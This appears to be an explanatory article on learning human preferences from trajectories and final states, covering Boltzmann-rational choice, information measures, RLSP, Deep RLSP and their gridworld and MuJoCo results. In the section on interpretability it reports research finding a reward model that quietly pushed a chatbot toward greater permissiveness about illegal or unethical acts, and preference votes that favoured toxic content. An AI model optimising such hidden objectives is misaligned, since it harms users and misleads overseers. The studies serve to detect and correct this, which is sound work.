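# Learning Readable Preferences from Agent Behaviour When the Final State Reveals Little

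## When the last state of a trajectory says little about what was wanted

Preference learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what people want from evidence about them, so that a machine can act on those preferences without anyone writing down every requirement. The evidence can be a demonstration, a choice between two options, a rating, or just the state in which someone left a room. When people write requirements by hand, they describe the task but predictably forget to list the many things the machine should not do while carrying it out.

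Judging a task by its final state saves the work of recording and reviewing the whole behaviour, and for many tasks it is enough. To find out whether a robot picked up an apple, one can check whether it is holding the apple. In *MotIF*, a study of how to judge robot motion, Hwang, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out that robotics has typically defined success this way, as a yes-or-no function of the last camera image and the task. They object that plenty of tasks also constrain how the robot does them. Someone who asks for lemonade may also want the robot to stay off the grass, and a picture of the delivered lemonade does not show where the robot walked.

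### A room with a carpet, a vase and a door

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that starts work in a room where Alice has already been moving about. The room has a vase in the middle, some carpet and a few doors. Suppose Alice has just walked to one of the doors, and the robot has to work out from this what she cares about.

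The *state* of the room is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next, including where Alice is, how fast she is moving, and whether the vase is whole. An *observation* is the part of the state the robot sees, such as one camera image. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error to collect reward), similarly defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a description that may omit some of it. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of Alice's walk to its end, or of observations and actions if only camera images are available. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, and the *final state* is the last state in the trajectory.

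The robot represents what Alice wants as a *reward function*, which scores each state. In the simplest version, which Shah and colleagues use, the score is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measured properties of the state, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on carpet. The *return* is the sum of these scores along the whole trajectory. Suppose Alice's reward function gives +5 for arriving at the door, −10 for a broken vase and −1.1 for each step on carpet. Two equally long paths lead to the door, both well clear of the vase. One takes two steps across the carpet, for a return of 5 − 2.2 = 2.8. The other keeps to the bare floor, for a return of 5.

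A real person with these tastes would not take the better path every single time. The usual model of this is *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its return:

P(path) ∝ exp(β × return)

The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the rule as the model that assumes the least about someone who, on average, comes within a fixed margin of the best available reward. With β = 1, the odds in favour of the bare floor are exp(2.2), about 9 to 1, so Alice avoids the carpet 90% of the time. If she did not mind carpet, the two returns would be equal and she would avoid it 50% of the time.

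In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the robot infers the weights from Alice's walk by assuming that she was acting on them. The robot could also learn from a *preference comparison*, a judgement that one trajectory or segment is better than another. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on such judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, called a tie, or said they could not compare the two. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) notes that researchers typically assume these judgements, too, are Boltzmann-rational in the return.

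### Counting the bits

"Says little" can be made exact with *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Write P for the preference and X for the evidence, and let H stand for uncertainty (entropy):

I(P; X) = H(P) − H(P | X)

A final state is *uninformative* about a preference when their mutual information, I(preference; final state), is near zero, meaning that the final state is about equally likely whichever candidate preference the person holds.

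The final state can never beat the whole trajectory on this measure, because it is a part of the trajectory. The information splits into two pieces:

I(preference; trajectory) = I(preference; final state) + I(preference; everything earlier | final state)

The last term is what the earlier steps add once the final state is known. It can be zero but not negative.

Now put Alice's numbers in. The robot begins with two hypotheses, each with probability 1/2: Alice dislikes walking on carpet, or she is indifferent. She ends up at the same door under both. The joint probabilities are:

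| | Avoids the carpet | Crosses the carpet |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes carpet | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Alice ends at the door with probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the final state gives 0 bits about her preference. The path gives some information. Before her preference is known, the uncertainty about which way she went is 0.881 bits, from the 70/30 split. Once it is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits if she avoids carpet 90% of the time and 1 bit if she avoids it half the time, for an average of 0.735 bits. The path therefore gives about 0.15 bits, the difference between 0.881 and 0.735.

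If the robot sees her avoid the carpet, the probability that she dislikes it rises from 0.50 to 0.45/0.70 = 0.64. If it sees her walk across, the probability drops to 0.05/0.30 = 0.17. The second update is larger but happens less often.

Watching the entire walk gives the robot only 0.15 bits, so 0.85 of its initial one bit of uncertainty remains. Even if Alice never stepped on a carpet she disliked, the path would give only 0.31 bits, because an indifferent person also misses the carpet half the time. Repeated walks help more. Each independent walk on which she avoids the carpet multiplies the odds of dislike by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so five such walks raise the probability to 0.95, while five photographs of Alice standing at the door leave it at 0.50.

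Now suppose that the carpet is deep and walking on it leaves footprints. The final state then shows which path she took and recovers all of the lost 0.15 bits. If half the footprints fade before the robot arrives, it recovers about 0.06 bits. Whether a final state is informative therefore depends as much on which actions leave lasting traces as on what the person wants. A broken vase stays broken, so in the room that Shah and colleagues describe, the robot can infer something about how Alice values vases from finding one intact. But it learns nothing about how she values carpets, because it would find the same final state whatever her reward function gave for them. Calling a final state "uninformative" doesn't mean much unless we name the preferences in question.

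Comparisons have the same problem. If Alice is shown two photographs of the robot at the same door and asked which she prefers, she has no reason to choose either, however strongly she feels about the carpet. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about votes between pairs of chatbot answers. If the answers in each pair are either both secular or both traditional, no number of votes can show whether people prefer secular answers. The paper calls the features that vary within pairs the *measurable* preferences of a dataset.

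### Five ways for the evidence to go missing

Alice's carpet is a case of *different paths to one endpoint*. Hwang and colleagues give a version with higher stakes, in which a robot has to move a cup past a laptop. The shortest route is fine if the cup is empty, and a detour is better if it holds water, but the cup arrives either way. The solution is to look at the path as well, which provides information that the endpoint doesn't. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two paths across a small grid with a rug in it. The comparison rules out every reward function under which walking over the rug is good, but it gives no information about whether the person values the goal, because both paths reach it.

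The final state can also miss *repeated or passing motion*, where the activity itself is the point and is over by the time anyone looks. Hwang and colleagues mention brushing hair, where success consists of repeated strokes that suit the type of hair, and shaking a drink, which one person does with vigorous vertical movements and another with careful side-to-side ones to avoid spilling after the straw has gone in. Running is the standard example, but the final state hides it only if the runner has stopped, not if the runner is in mid-stride. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, found that a single state specified running forwards or backwards very well for a simulated two-legged "cheetah", because their states included the speed of every joint. Jumping was harder to specify. A state from the middle of a leap shows a body in the air at high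 speed, which they suspect is too little information to determine what the jump looked like. A state in which the cheetah balances on one leg was more useful, because its low speed rules out that the cheetah was in the middle of a flip.

Sometimes *the person never had occasion to affect the thing in question*. Shah and colleagues built a room in which the vase stands far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but directly on the robot's route. Alice leaves the vase intact whether she loves it or hates it. Their algorithm, which was given her starting point, assigned broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked straight through the vase. They also give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but which is there in spite of what they do, so a method based on the results of human effort will miss this preference. In an example from Lindner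 and colleagues, Bob's room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it, and the mess is poor evidence of how clean he would like the room to be. Watching more closely would not help in any of these cases. In the room with the faraway vase, the whole trajectory carries about as little information on vases as its last state does, so the robot would have to see Alice in other situations or ask her.

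The final state may contain the evidence while *the observation omits it*. A still image does not show speed. Lindner and colleagues warn of this in the caption to a picture of their balancing cheetah, where they note that the algorithm's input included joint velocities and that the task was therefore easier than the picture suggests. As long as the image depends on Alice's preference only by way of the state, the image can carry at most as much information as the state does:

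I(preference; final image) ≤ I(preference; final state)

Several images in a row will often show speed when a single image does not. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games, they let the learned reward depend on the four preceding frames instead of one. Other quantities stay hidden however long the video runs. Standard simulated robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues dropped this penalty from their tasks because a person watching the robot cannot see torque directly, and so would never have taught the penalty to the agent.

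Finally, *the record may stop before the consequences appear*. A robot overwaters the houseplants, the recording ends, and the plants die the following week. The last recorded state shows damp soil and healthy leaves, just as it would after a sensible watering. Earlier frames may show how much water went in, but that helps only a viewer who knows about plants. Shah and colleagues raise a related worry that a robot may consider only part of a long human plan and so infer the wrong reward. Very short clips probably have the same problem. On the Atari game Qbert, the agent that Christiano and colleagues trained on human judgements failed to clear the first level, and they suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. When a program that could read the true score made the comparisons instead, the agent eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement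 learning, which suggests that people had trouble judging a second or two of play.

These causes combine freely in practice. A photograph of a delivered parcel conceals the route, the speed and whatever has broken inside the box.

### What "interpretable" asks for

Suppose the robot has inferred a reward function from watching Alice for a week, and someone has to decide whether to let it act on that function. If the function is a large neural network, that person can test it on examples, or train the robot on it and see what happens. If it is a line that reads "−1.1 for each step on carpet", the person can ask Alice whether that is right. One walk left the robot with 0.85 bits of uncertainty about the carpet, and a truthful yes or no removes all of it. Alice might also reply that the carpet was wet that week. Neither of the robot's two hypotheses included that possibility, and more watching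 would only have made the robot more confident in one of them.

An *interpretable* preference is one in a form that a person can read, check and correct, such as rules, named features or sentences. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, define the word as "loosely speaking, human-readable", and restrict the learned reward function to a form that people can follow. They argue persuasively that this matters because nobody has the person's true preferences in numerical form to compare with the learned ones. Judging whether a learned reward function matches what the person wants therefore depends on somebody understanding how it is built and what it will lead an agent to do. Neural networks are notoriously hard to understand in that way.

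A readable label can still be wrong. The feature that a programmer named "steps on carpet" may respond to any dark patch of floor. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a test for this. An evaluator scores a set of examples using only the written description of the learned objective. The objective counts as human-interpretable if the average gap between the evaluator's scores and its own stays below a fixed threshold. The dark-patch detector would fail if the examples included a dark wooden floor. Chen and colleagues use a panel of language models instead of a human evaluator, which is cheaper but, as they acknowledge, introduces those models' biases.

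When the test is applied to Alice, an evaluator who has only photographs of the door cannot score "steps on carpet". A preference about how something is done refers to events along the way, so a person needs to see those events to check it, even if the preference is readable.

The benefit of checking learned preferences is easiest to see in work on language models, where the same problem arises with chatbot answers instead of walks across a room. Chen and colleagues took a publicly available reward model that was supposed to make a chatbot more helpful, trained a chatbot on it, and broke the reward down into a short weighted list of objectives in plain English. One representative list had more specific and clear practical advice at the top, then longer answers, and then, with a small weight, greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts, which nobody had asked for. Their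 method found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs, while the simpler approach of showing a language model a random sample of answers and asking it for a list found none. A checker who ran their method only once would still have had roughly a 40% chance of missing the problem.

Movva and colleagues also used the preferences they found to correct the data. In votes from LMArena, a site where people choose between the answers of two chatbots, the strongest preference they could identify was against refusals. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 31 percentage points after they controlled for length, and the votes often favoured toxic content. Because the preference was in readable form, they could pick out the harmful examples and relabel them. A reward model trained on the corrected votes scored 37% better on safety in a standard test, with no loss in overall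 performance.

*MAPLE* (2024) is a framework that expresses a preference as a weighted sum of concepts in ordinary language. Part of its appeal is that a person can audit the preference before the system starts to optimise its behaviour for it, when a mistake only needs correcting.

Three outside researchers reviewed 47 of Movva and colleagues' features and rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. Movva and colleagues still caution that a short description will rarely capture everything a feature responds to, and they recommend checking the underlying examples before relying on one. Examples alone are also hard to interpret. When Chen and colleagues showed people sample answers chosen to illustrate an objective, the participants picked the correct objective out of four 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

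## Inferring a preference from the final state alone

If a vase has stood for months in the middle of a busy room and is still intact, people have probably been walking around it on purpose. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), uses this kind of reasoning to infer a person's reward function from a single state of the environment they acted in. It does inverse reinforcement learning without the usual record of actions and earlier states. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah described a robot that knows physics but has never come across people. It would be surprised to find so much of the Earth's liquid in glasses, which tip over easily, and could conclude that somebody wants it there.

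The robot looks for signs of effort. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain the idea with a version that would be far too slow to run. For each possible reward function, the robot simulates what Alice would have done if she had it, and keeps the ones that lead to the state it found. Keeping a vase intact takes some care, so most reward functions that don't reward intact vases end with a broken one. Dust settles on a vase whatever Alice wants, so a dusty vase is no evidence of her preferences about dust.

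### From one state to a list of weights

RLSP requires the features, a model of how the world responds to each action (its *dynamics*), the number of steps T for which Alice has been acting (the *horizon*), and either her starting state or a probability for each possible starting state. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, r(s) = θ · f(s), and the algorithm has to find the weights θ.

Alice is Boltzmann-rational at every step. In state s, she takes action a with probability

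π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q(s, a) is the reward of the current state plus the value she can expect afterwards if she takes action a. V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all her actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Both depend on how many steps remain. If each action has only one possible outcome, this is equivalent to the rule for whole paths in the carpet example, with β = 1.

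Multiplying the probabilities of Alice's choices by those of the world's responses gives the probability of a complete trajectory. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would now pick the weights that make the observed trajectory most probable. RLSP has only the last state, s₀, so it adds up every past that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

It then improves the weights by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly moving them a little in the direction that raises the logarithm of this sum. The direction is

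∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(past, s₀ | θ)

The last factor is the gradient that inverse reinforcement learning would use if the robot had watched that past. RLSP averages these gradients, weighting each by the probability of its past given the state the robot found and the current reward weights. Changing the reward weights changes these probabilities, so the algorithm has to recalculate the average after each update.

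For a single past in a world without chance, the gradient is the feature counts along that past minus the counts expected from a person with weights θ who started in the same place. If the simulated Alice steps on less carpet than expected, the weight on carpet goes down. When outcomes depend on chance, the exact formula includes a correction, because Alice chose each action before knowing its outcome.

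Even a small world has too many possible pasts to list. With five possible actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences. RLSP avoids listing them by using *dynamic programming*, which solves each small part of a problem once and reuses the answer. One sweep runs backwards from the last step and works out how Alice would act from each state and what features she would encounter on average before the end. A second sweep runs forwards from the start. For each state, it stores the probability that Alice has arrived there and the sum of the gradient contributions from all routes to that state, each weighted by the route's probability. Routes that meet in the same state at the same time have the same future, so the sweep only needs the totals from the previous step. At the end, the algorithm looks up the state the robot found and divides its gradient total by its probability.

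The computation now grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the sweeps must still visit every state, which restricts RLSP to toy environments. A later version by Lindner and colleagues avoids this with neural networks and behaves the same way in the small test worlds described below.

Shah and colleagues also tried an algorithm that samples a range of plausible reward functions instead of returning the single best one. It was slower and noisier, so they did not pursue it, but they point out that the robot could use the samples to find which weights it is unsure of and ask Alice about them.

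### A vase on one of two routes

Suppose that two equally long routes lead to Alice's goal and one of them goes through a vase. Breaking it costs her w. Since the returns of the two routes differ by w, the chance that the robot finds the vase intact is

P(intact) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w))

P(intact) is 0.50 if w = 0 and 0.88 if w = 2. A larger w makes an intact vase more likely, so RLSP pushes w up. The strength of the push is the slope of ln P(intact), which equals 1 − P(intact), the chance that Alice would have broken the vase. It is 0.50 at w = 0 and 0.12 at w = 2. The counting rule gives the same answer, because every past that fits the evidence contains no broken vases, while the current weights predict an average of 0.50 or 0.12 broken vases.

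The slope never reaches zero, so on this evidence alone w would increase without limit. In their experiments, Shah and colleagues prevented that with a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped distribution that makes large weights improbable from the start. If the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, w settles at about 0.40, where 1 − P(intact) = w. This mild penalty seems right after one walk.

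Suppose Alice makes ten trips and chooses her route independently each time. The vase survives all ten with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if she is indifferent to it, and 0.28 if w = 2. An intact vase therefore favours w = 2 over w = 0 by nearly 290 to 1, compared with less than 2 to 1 after a single trip. Looking at the room once, after the last trip, provides evidence about all ten, because a break on any of them would still be visible.

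If the vase is in a far corner that no sensible route passes, P(intact) is 1 for every value of w, so the slope is zero and the weight stays at its prior value. In practice, there is usually a roundabout route past the vase. If that detour lowers Alice's return by 5 units, an indifferent Alice would break the vase only 0.7% of the time, and the slope falls from 0.50 to 0.007.

### Six tests and three simpler rules

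Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in *gridworlds*, small simulated rooms made of squares. In each one, the robot arrives with a reward function for its task, and all but one of these reward functions leave out something Alice cares about. The robot adds what it inferred to what it was told:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ × θ_specified

They tuned λ, which sets the balance between the two, and did the same for the competing methods. The simplest method follows only the specified reward. Another also penalises any change from the feature values the robot found on arrival. The third uses *relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. It penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

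When the robot knew where Alice had started, the results were:

| | Specified reward only | Penalty for deviations | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
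| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. Penalising deviations led the robot to break the train immediately, because the train's position is one of the features and breaking the train stopped it from moving. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because the position would have changed whatever Alice wanted.

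In the apple world, the specified reward is zero, so the robot has to infer the task. It finds two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started. Apples don't get into baskets on their own, so RLSP gave apples in the basket a positive weight, and the robot continued picking. With either penalty, the robot had no reason to act.

The battery world has a train that stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and one is left. The robot's instructions include keeping the train running in the easy version, but only reaching a door in the hard version. Both penalties count using up a battery as damage, so neither can solve the hard version. RLSP solved it because the missing battery and the running train together suggest that Alice thought it was worth using a battery to keep the train running.

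The inferred weights are less impressive than the behaviour they produce. In the battery world, RLSP inferred that Alice wants the train to run and also that she dislikes batteries, because one final state can hardly separate the two. In the room with the vase on the way, it gave carpets a small positive weight because most routes to Alice's door cross them. Neither mistake did any harm in these tests, but a robot that gives batteries a negative weight might throw out the spares in another house. A person reading the list of weights could catch the error.

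RLSP failed only the far-away vase test, which both penalties passed because they don't depend on where Alice walked. Shah and colleagues found that RLSP also passes if the robot doesn't know where she started and treats every state as an equally likely start. Some of the simulated Alices then start at the purple door, and their shortest route to the black door runs through the vase.

The two-route example shows why this works. If Alice is equally likely to have started where one of two routes breaks the vase or where no sensible route does, the push at w = 0 is 0.17. That is more than the zero for a vase known to be out of her way and less than the 0.50 for a vase known to be in it. Shah and colleagues saw both effects, since the uniform prior also weakened the penalty for breaking the vase in the ordinary room. It also brought the spurious weight on carpets close to zero.

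They think the uniform prior protects against overfitting to the few pasts that fit a known start. This may be too favourable a view of the prior. If Alice really did start in the far corner, the intact vase is no evidence that she likes it, and the robot spares the vase only because it wrongly infers that she avoided it. The mistake is harmless with vases, which people usually want intact, but it would make the robot needlessly careful around a cardboard box that Alice would be happy to see flattened.

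### How long Alice has been acting

The horizon T matters because an untouched vase is stronger evidence of a preference after a year than after a minute. Using the uniform prior over starting states, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP wrong values of T and measured how much of the achievable reward the robot obtained.

Performance fell when T was too short, because one or two actions by Alice could serve many different goals. When T was too long, RLSP still learned what to leave alone, and the evidence for sparing the vase grew stronger, but it got worse at learning tasks. For example, if Alice collected only two apples in 100 steps, she can't care much about apples. In the battery world, the state of the train implies that it received its battery two steps before the robot arrived. With T = 100, Alice must have waited until step 98 to put it in, which hardly any reward function explains.

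Shah and colleagues call the decline graceful because, at worst, the robot does about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call the method highly sensitive to T. Both descriptions are fair, and which one matters depends on whether the robot is meant to learn prohibitions or tasks.

Chandra and colleagues remove the fixed horizon. Their algorithm considers pasts of every length and allows for snapshots taken partway through a task. It builds each past backwards from the snapshot, making a weighted random choice at every step about whether to go back further. They borrowed the technique from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most rays from a lamp never reach it. Ten samples per goal gave results comparable to those of an earlier method that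 needed over 300,000 in a grid of 49 squares.

They also compared the algorithm's estimates with the judgements of 200 people. In one task, someone spelling a word with six letter blocks had left the room because of an interruption, such as a fire alarm, and participants had to guess from the blocks on the table which ones the person had touched. The algorithm's estimates correlated strongly with their guesses. This suggests that people readily reconstruct part of a trajectory from its last state, at least when the blocks are still where someone put them. However, the method chooses among a short list of goals, so it would need extending to estimate how much Alice minds breaking a vase on the way to a goal.

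### What the inferred preferences are good for

A robot that pursued only the inferred reward would usually stand still. RLSP assumes that Alice was working towards the state the robot found, so that state tends to score highest, and most changes look like damage. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* (2020), which extends the work. He argues that the method is especially good for learning what a robot should leave unchanged, which people forget to mention. He thinks the robot should treat the inferred reward as a starting belief and revise it while interacting with the person.

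This makes RLSP similar to the impact penalties it was compared with. Shah and Krasheninnikov object that penalising impact also discourages changes people want. A robot sent for coffee, for example, might buy a cup instead of making one, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee machine. The hard battery test supports their objection. But a penalty can protect things Alice never had a reason to protect, such as the far-away vase. Anyone mainly concerned with ruling out disasters should therefore be reluctant to replace the penalty with a method that relies on a correct model of Alice.

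A robot could also ignore Alice's history and consider only how hard each change would be to reverse. This would protect the vase, and it would sensibly allow more risk with a plastic vase that has a dozen replacements in the cupboard. It would help less with a heap of papers on a desk, which may be rubbish or in an order only Alice understands.

The robot still has to reconcile the reward it infers with its instructions. If Alice's room is a mess, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to clean it, even when she has just asked it to. Adding the inferred reward to the specified one is a stopgap. Shah and colleagues tried building the specified reward into the prior instead, and this performed about as well, perhaps slightly less reliably. Ideally, Shah and Krasheninnikov would have the robot notice the conflict and ask Alice. They also suggest separating the task she was pursuing,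 such as getting to the black door, from the things she wanted to keep as they were. Observing several people might help the robot distinguish the two, because people's tasks differ but most people want vases to stay whole.

### Where the assumptions give way

RLSP depends heavily on knowing how the world works, and a robot cannot learn that from a single state. If the robot doesn't know that dust settles by itself, it will treat a dusty vase as evidence that Alice made it dusty on purpose. The choice of features matters just as much. If the reward function is unrestricted, the best explanation of any room is that Alice wanted exactly that room, and the robot learns nothing it can use elsewhere.

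The robot may also arrive at a time when the state of the house is misleading. If Alice is repainting the kitchen, the robot finds the furniture under sheets and may try to keep it there. Alice may also share the house with people who want other things, and the algorithm would fit a single reward function to the results of everyone's actions.

Alice may also still be learning how to get what she wants. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring that person's preferences, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their observer sees the behaviour as it happens, so it could notice Alice getting better at steering around the furniture. A robot that sees only the final state cannot tell whether a broken vase dates from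 her first week, when she was still clumsy.

RLSP also fails to infer preferences for conditions that exist without human effort, such as oxygen in the air. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable systems. A robot that tidies a kitchen will not alter the atmosphere, but a system that runs heavy industry might, and RLSP could not infer from the state of the world before the system started that it should avoid doing so.

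Recent household robots use the final state without simulating how it came about. In *OMAR* (2026), a robot has to put an unfamiliar item on an already organised shelf. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and outputs text, labels each object and describes attributes such as its contents and packaging. A language model then infers how the shelf is organised and ranks possible places for the new item, without the user stating any preferences. The placements were more coherent than those of baselines that used a single view or only the geometry of the scene. Because the descriptions are in words, a person can check whether the robot has misidentified an object.

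Inferring a preference from the final state works best when the shelf is well filled. Three tins on an otherwise empty shelf are consistent with almost any way of organising it. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) notes that models which rely on the current scene do poorly when the scene is sparsely filled. The benchmark it introduces, PARSEC, therefore lets the robot combine the current arrangement with earlier observations of the user putting things away.

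## Scaling up, and the cheap substitutes that sometimes did better

Exact RLSP has to visit every state of the environment, so it can't be used on a robot whose joints move continuously. Lindner and colleagues built *Deep RLSP* for such robots. It samples a few hundred plausible pasts instead, and it needs little human input. By their count, using preference comparisons to teach a simulated cheetah to run takes 750 human judgements, while Deep RLSP starts from a single state. They also tried two shortcuts that ignore the past, and one of them scored more than twice as high as the full algorithm on one task.

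### Running a simulation backwards

An ordinary simulation alternates between a policy, which picks an action, and a model of the dynamics, which gives the next state. Deep RLSP does the reverse. An *inverse policy* estimates which action Alice has just taken, given the state she ended up in. An *inverse dynamics model* then estimates the state she took it from:

s₀ → a₋₁ → s₋₁ → a₋₂ → s₋₂ → …

Each backward step depends only on the state it starts from, because once the simulation has reached s₋₁, the later states add no information about how Alice got there.

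The reward is still a weighted sum of features, r(s) = θ · f(s). To update the weights, the algorithm

1. simulates T steps backwards from the observed state and adds up the features along the way;
2. simulates T steps forwards from wherever the backward run ended, using the policy that suits the current weights, and adds up the features again;
3. subtracts the forward total from the backward total and moves the weights in that direction.

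In symbols, with each average taken over 200 simulated runs:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) ≈ average of Σ f(s) over backward runs − average of Σ f(s) over forward runs

As in exact RLSP, finding an intact vase lowers the weight on broken vases as long as the forward runs still break some. The updates stop when the forward and backward runs contain the same features. This formula omits the exact version's correction for chance, which averages to zero and takes a lot of computation.

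None of the training requires a person. Lindner and colleagues trained the inverse dynamics model on 1,000 runs of a robot moving at random. They trained the forward policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The inverse policy learned from the forward policy's behaviour, so they had to update it whenever the weights changed. They used the simulator for the forward dynamics instead of learning them.

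Deep RLSP also loses most of the exact version's ability to use Alice's starting point. Someone who sees Alice walking out of San Francisco airport should infer a different flight if she set off from Tokyo than from New York. The inverse models are trained on journeys of every kind, so they can't make that distinction. In return, T no longer has to match how long Alice has been acting, so Lindner and colleagues could start with one step and gradually lengthen the simulation during training, which they found crucial. The method could wrongly infer that Alice began exactly where she is now and did nothing. They did not see this happen, and giving more weight to pasts with a plausible starting point made little difference.

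### Why the features come first

If the reward function were one large neural network, the gradient could not be relied on to find the relevant features, because it comes from a single state, which contains almost no information about which features matter. The network could fit the evidence by giving a reward of 1 to precisely that state and 0 to everything else, the same problem that exact RLSP has with an unrestricted reward function.

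Lindner and colleagues therefore learn the features beforehand, without reference to anyone's preferences. They use a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks: one turns each state into a list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the state from that list. It trains on 100 random runs and produces 30 numbers per state. The algorithm then only has to infer 30 weights, and a weighted sum of 30 features can hardly single out one state.

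This makes the learned preferences harder to read. Exact RLSP returned a weight labelled "broken vases", which Alice could confirm or correct. Deep RLSP returns 30 weights on unnamed features, and asking Alice whether feature 17 should have a weight of 0.4 would be pointless. A person can still watch the resulting behaviour.

### Two ways to skip the past

If a competent agent passed through a state, the state was probably a good one to be in. *AverageFeatures* turns this thought directly into a reward. It sets the weights to the features of the observed state, divided by the length of the feature vector:

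θ = f(s₀) / ‖f(s₀)‖

If there are several observed states, it averages their feature vectors. *Waypoints* treats each observed state as a place the agent might aim for, and rewards being close to any one of them:

r(s) = the largest value of [f(sᵢ) / ‖f(sᵢ)‖] · f(s) over the observed states sᵢ

Neither needs an inverse policy, an inverse dynamics model or any simulation of the past, although both need the learned features.

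AverageFeatures rewards having more of whatever features the observed state had, not just resembling that state. In an invented example, the observed state has only two features, a forward speed of 3 and a body height of 4. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives weights of 0.6 and 0.8, so the observed state scores 5. A state with the same height and twice the speed scores 6.8. This suits a robot that is supposed to run as fast as it can, but any feature that was at zero gets a weight of zero, however much the person cared about keeping it there.

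### What happened on the simulated robots

The tests used three simple robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a pendulum to be balanced upright, a two-legged cheetah and a one-legged hopper. An agent trained on the true reward stood in for the person. Each method inferred a reward from 1, 10 or 50 states taken from that agent's behaviour. Lindner and colleagues then trained a new agent on the inferred reward and scored it with the true reward.

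They also ran GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains an agent so that a classifier can't tell its behaviour from a demonstration. GAIL had an advantage because it received the action and the next state along with every observed state. The table gives average returns, with standard errors in brackets.

| Task, with the return of the agent that knew the true reward | States | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Waypoints | GAIL |
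|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (1,000) | 1 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | – | 1,000 (0) |
| | 10 | 335 (333) | 3 (1) | 4 (1) | 1,000 (0) |
| | 50 | 339 (331) | 6 (4) | 3.7 (0.3) | 1,000 (0) |
| Cheetah, forwards (13,236) | 1 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | – | −288 (55) |
| | 10 | 6,917 (421) | 6,245 (2,352) | −10 (23) | −296 (172) |
| | 50 | 6,078 (589) | 4,504 (2,970) | −126 (38) | −54 (295) |
| Cheetah, backwards (13,361) | 1 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | – | −335 (46) |
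| | 10 | 7,917 (249) | 12,829 (651) | −80 (388) | −283 (45) |
| | 50 | 7,588 (171) | 11,616 (178) | −509 (87) | 2,113 (1,015) |
| Hopper, episode ends at a fall (3,274) | 1 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | – | 991 (9) |
| | 10 | 47 (21) | 159 (126) | 58 (7) | 813 (200) |
| | 50 | 72 (1) | 65 (36) | 14 (4) | 501 (227) |
| Hopper, penalty for a fall (3,363) | 1 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | – | 990 (9) |
| | 10 | 2,998 (62) | 3,103 (64) | 709 (133) | 784 (229) |
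| | 50 | 1,667 (737) | 2,078 (581) | 1,612 (785) | 508 (259) |

With one state, Waypoints is the same as AverageFeatures, hence the dashes.

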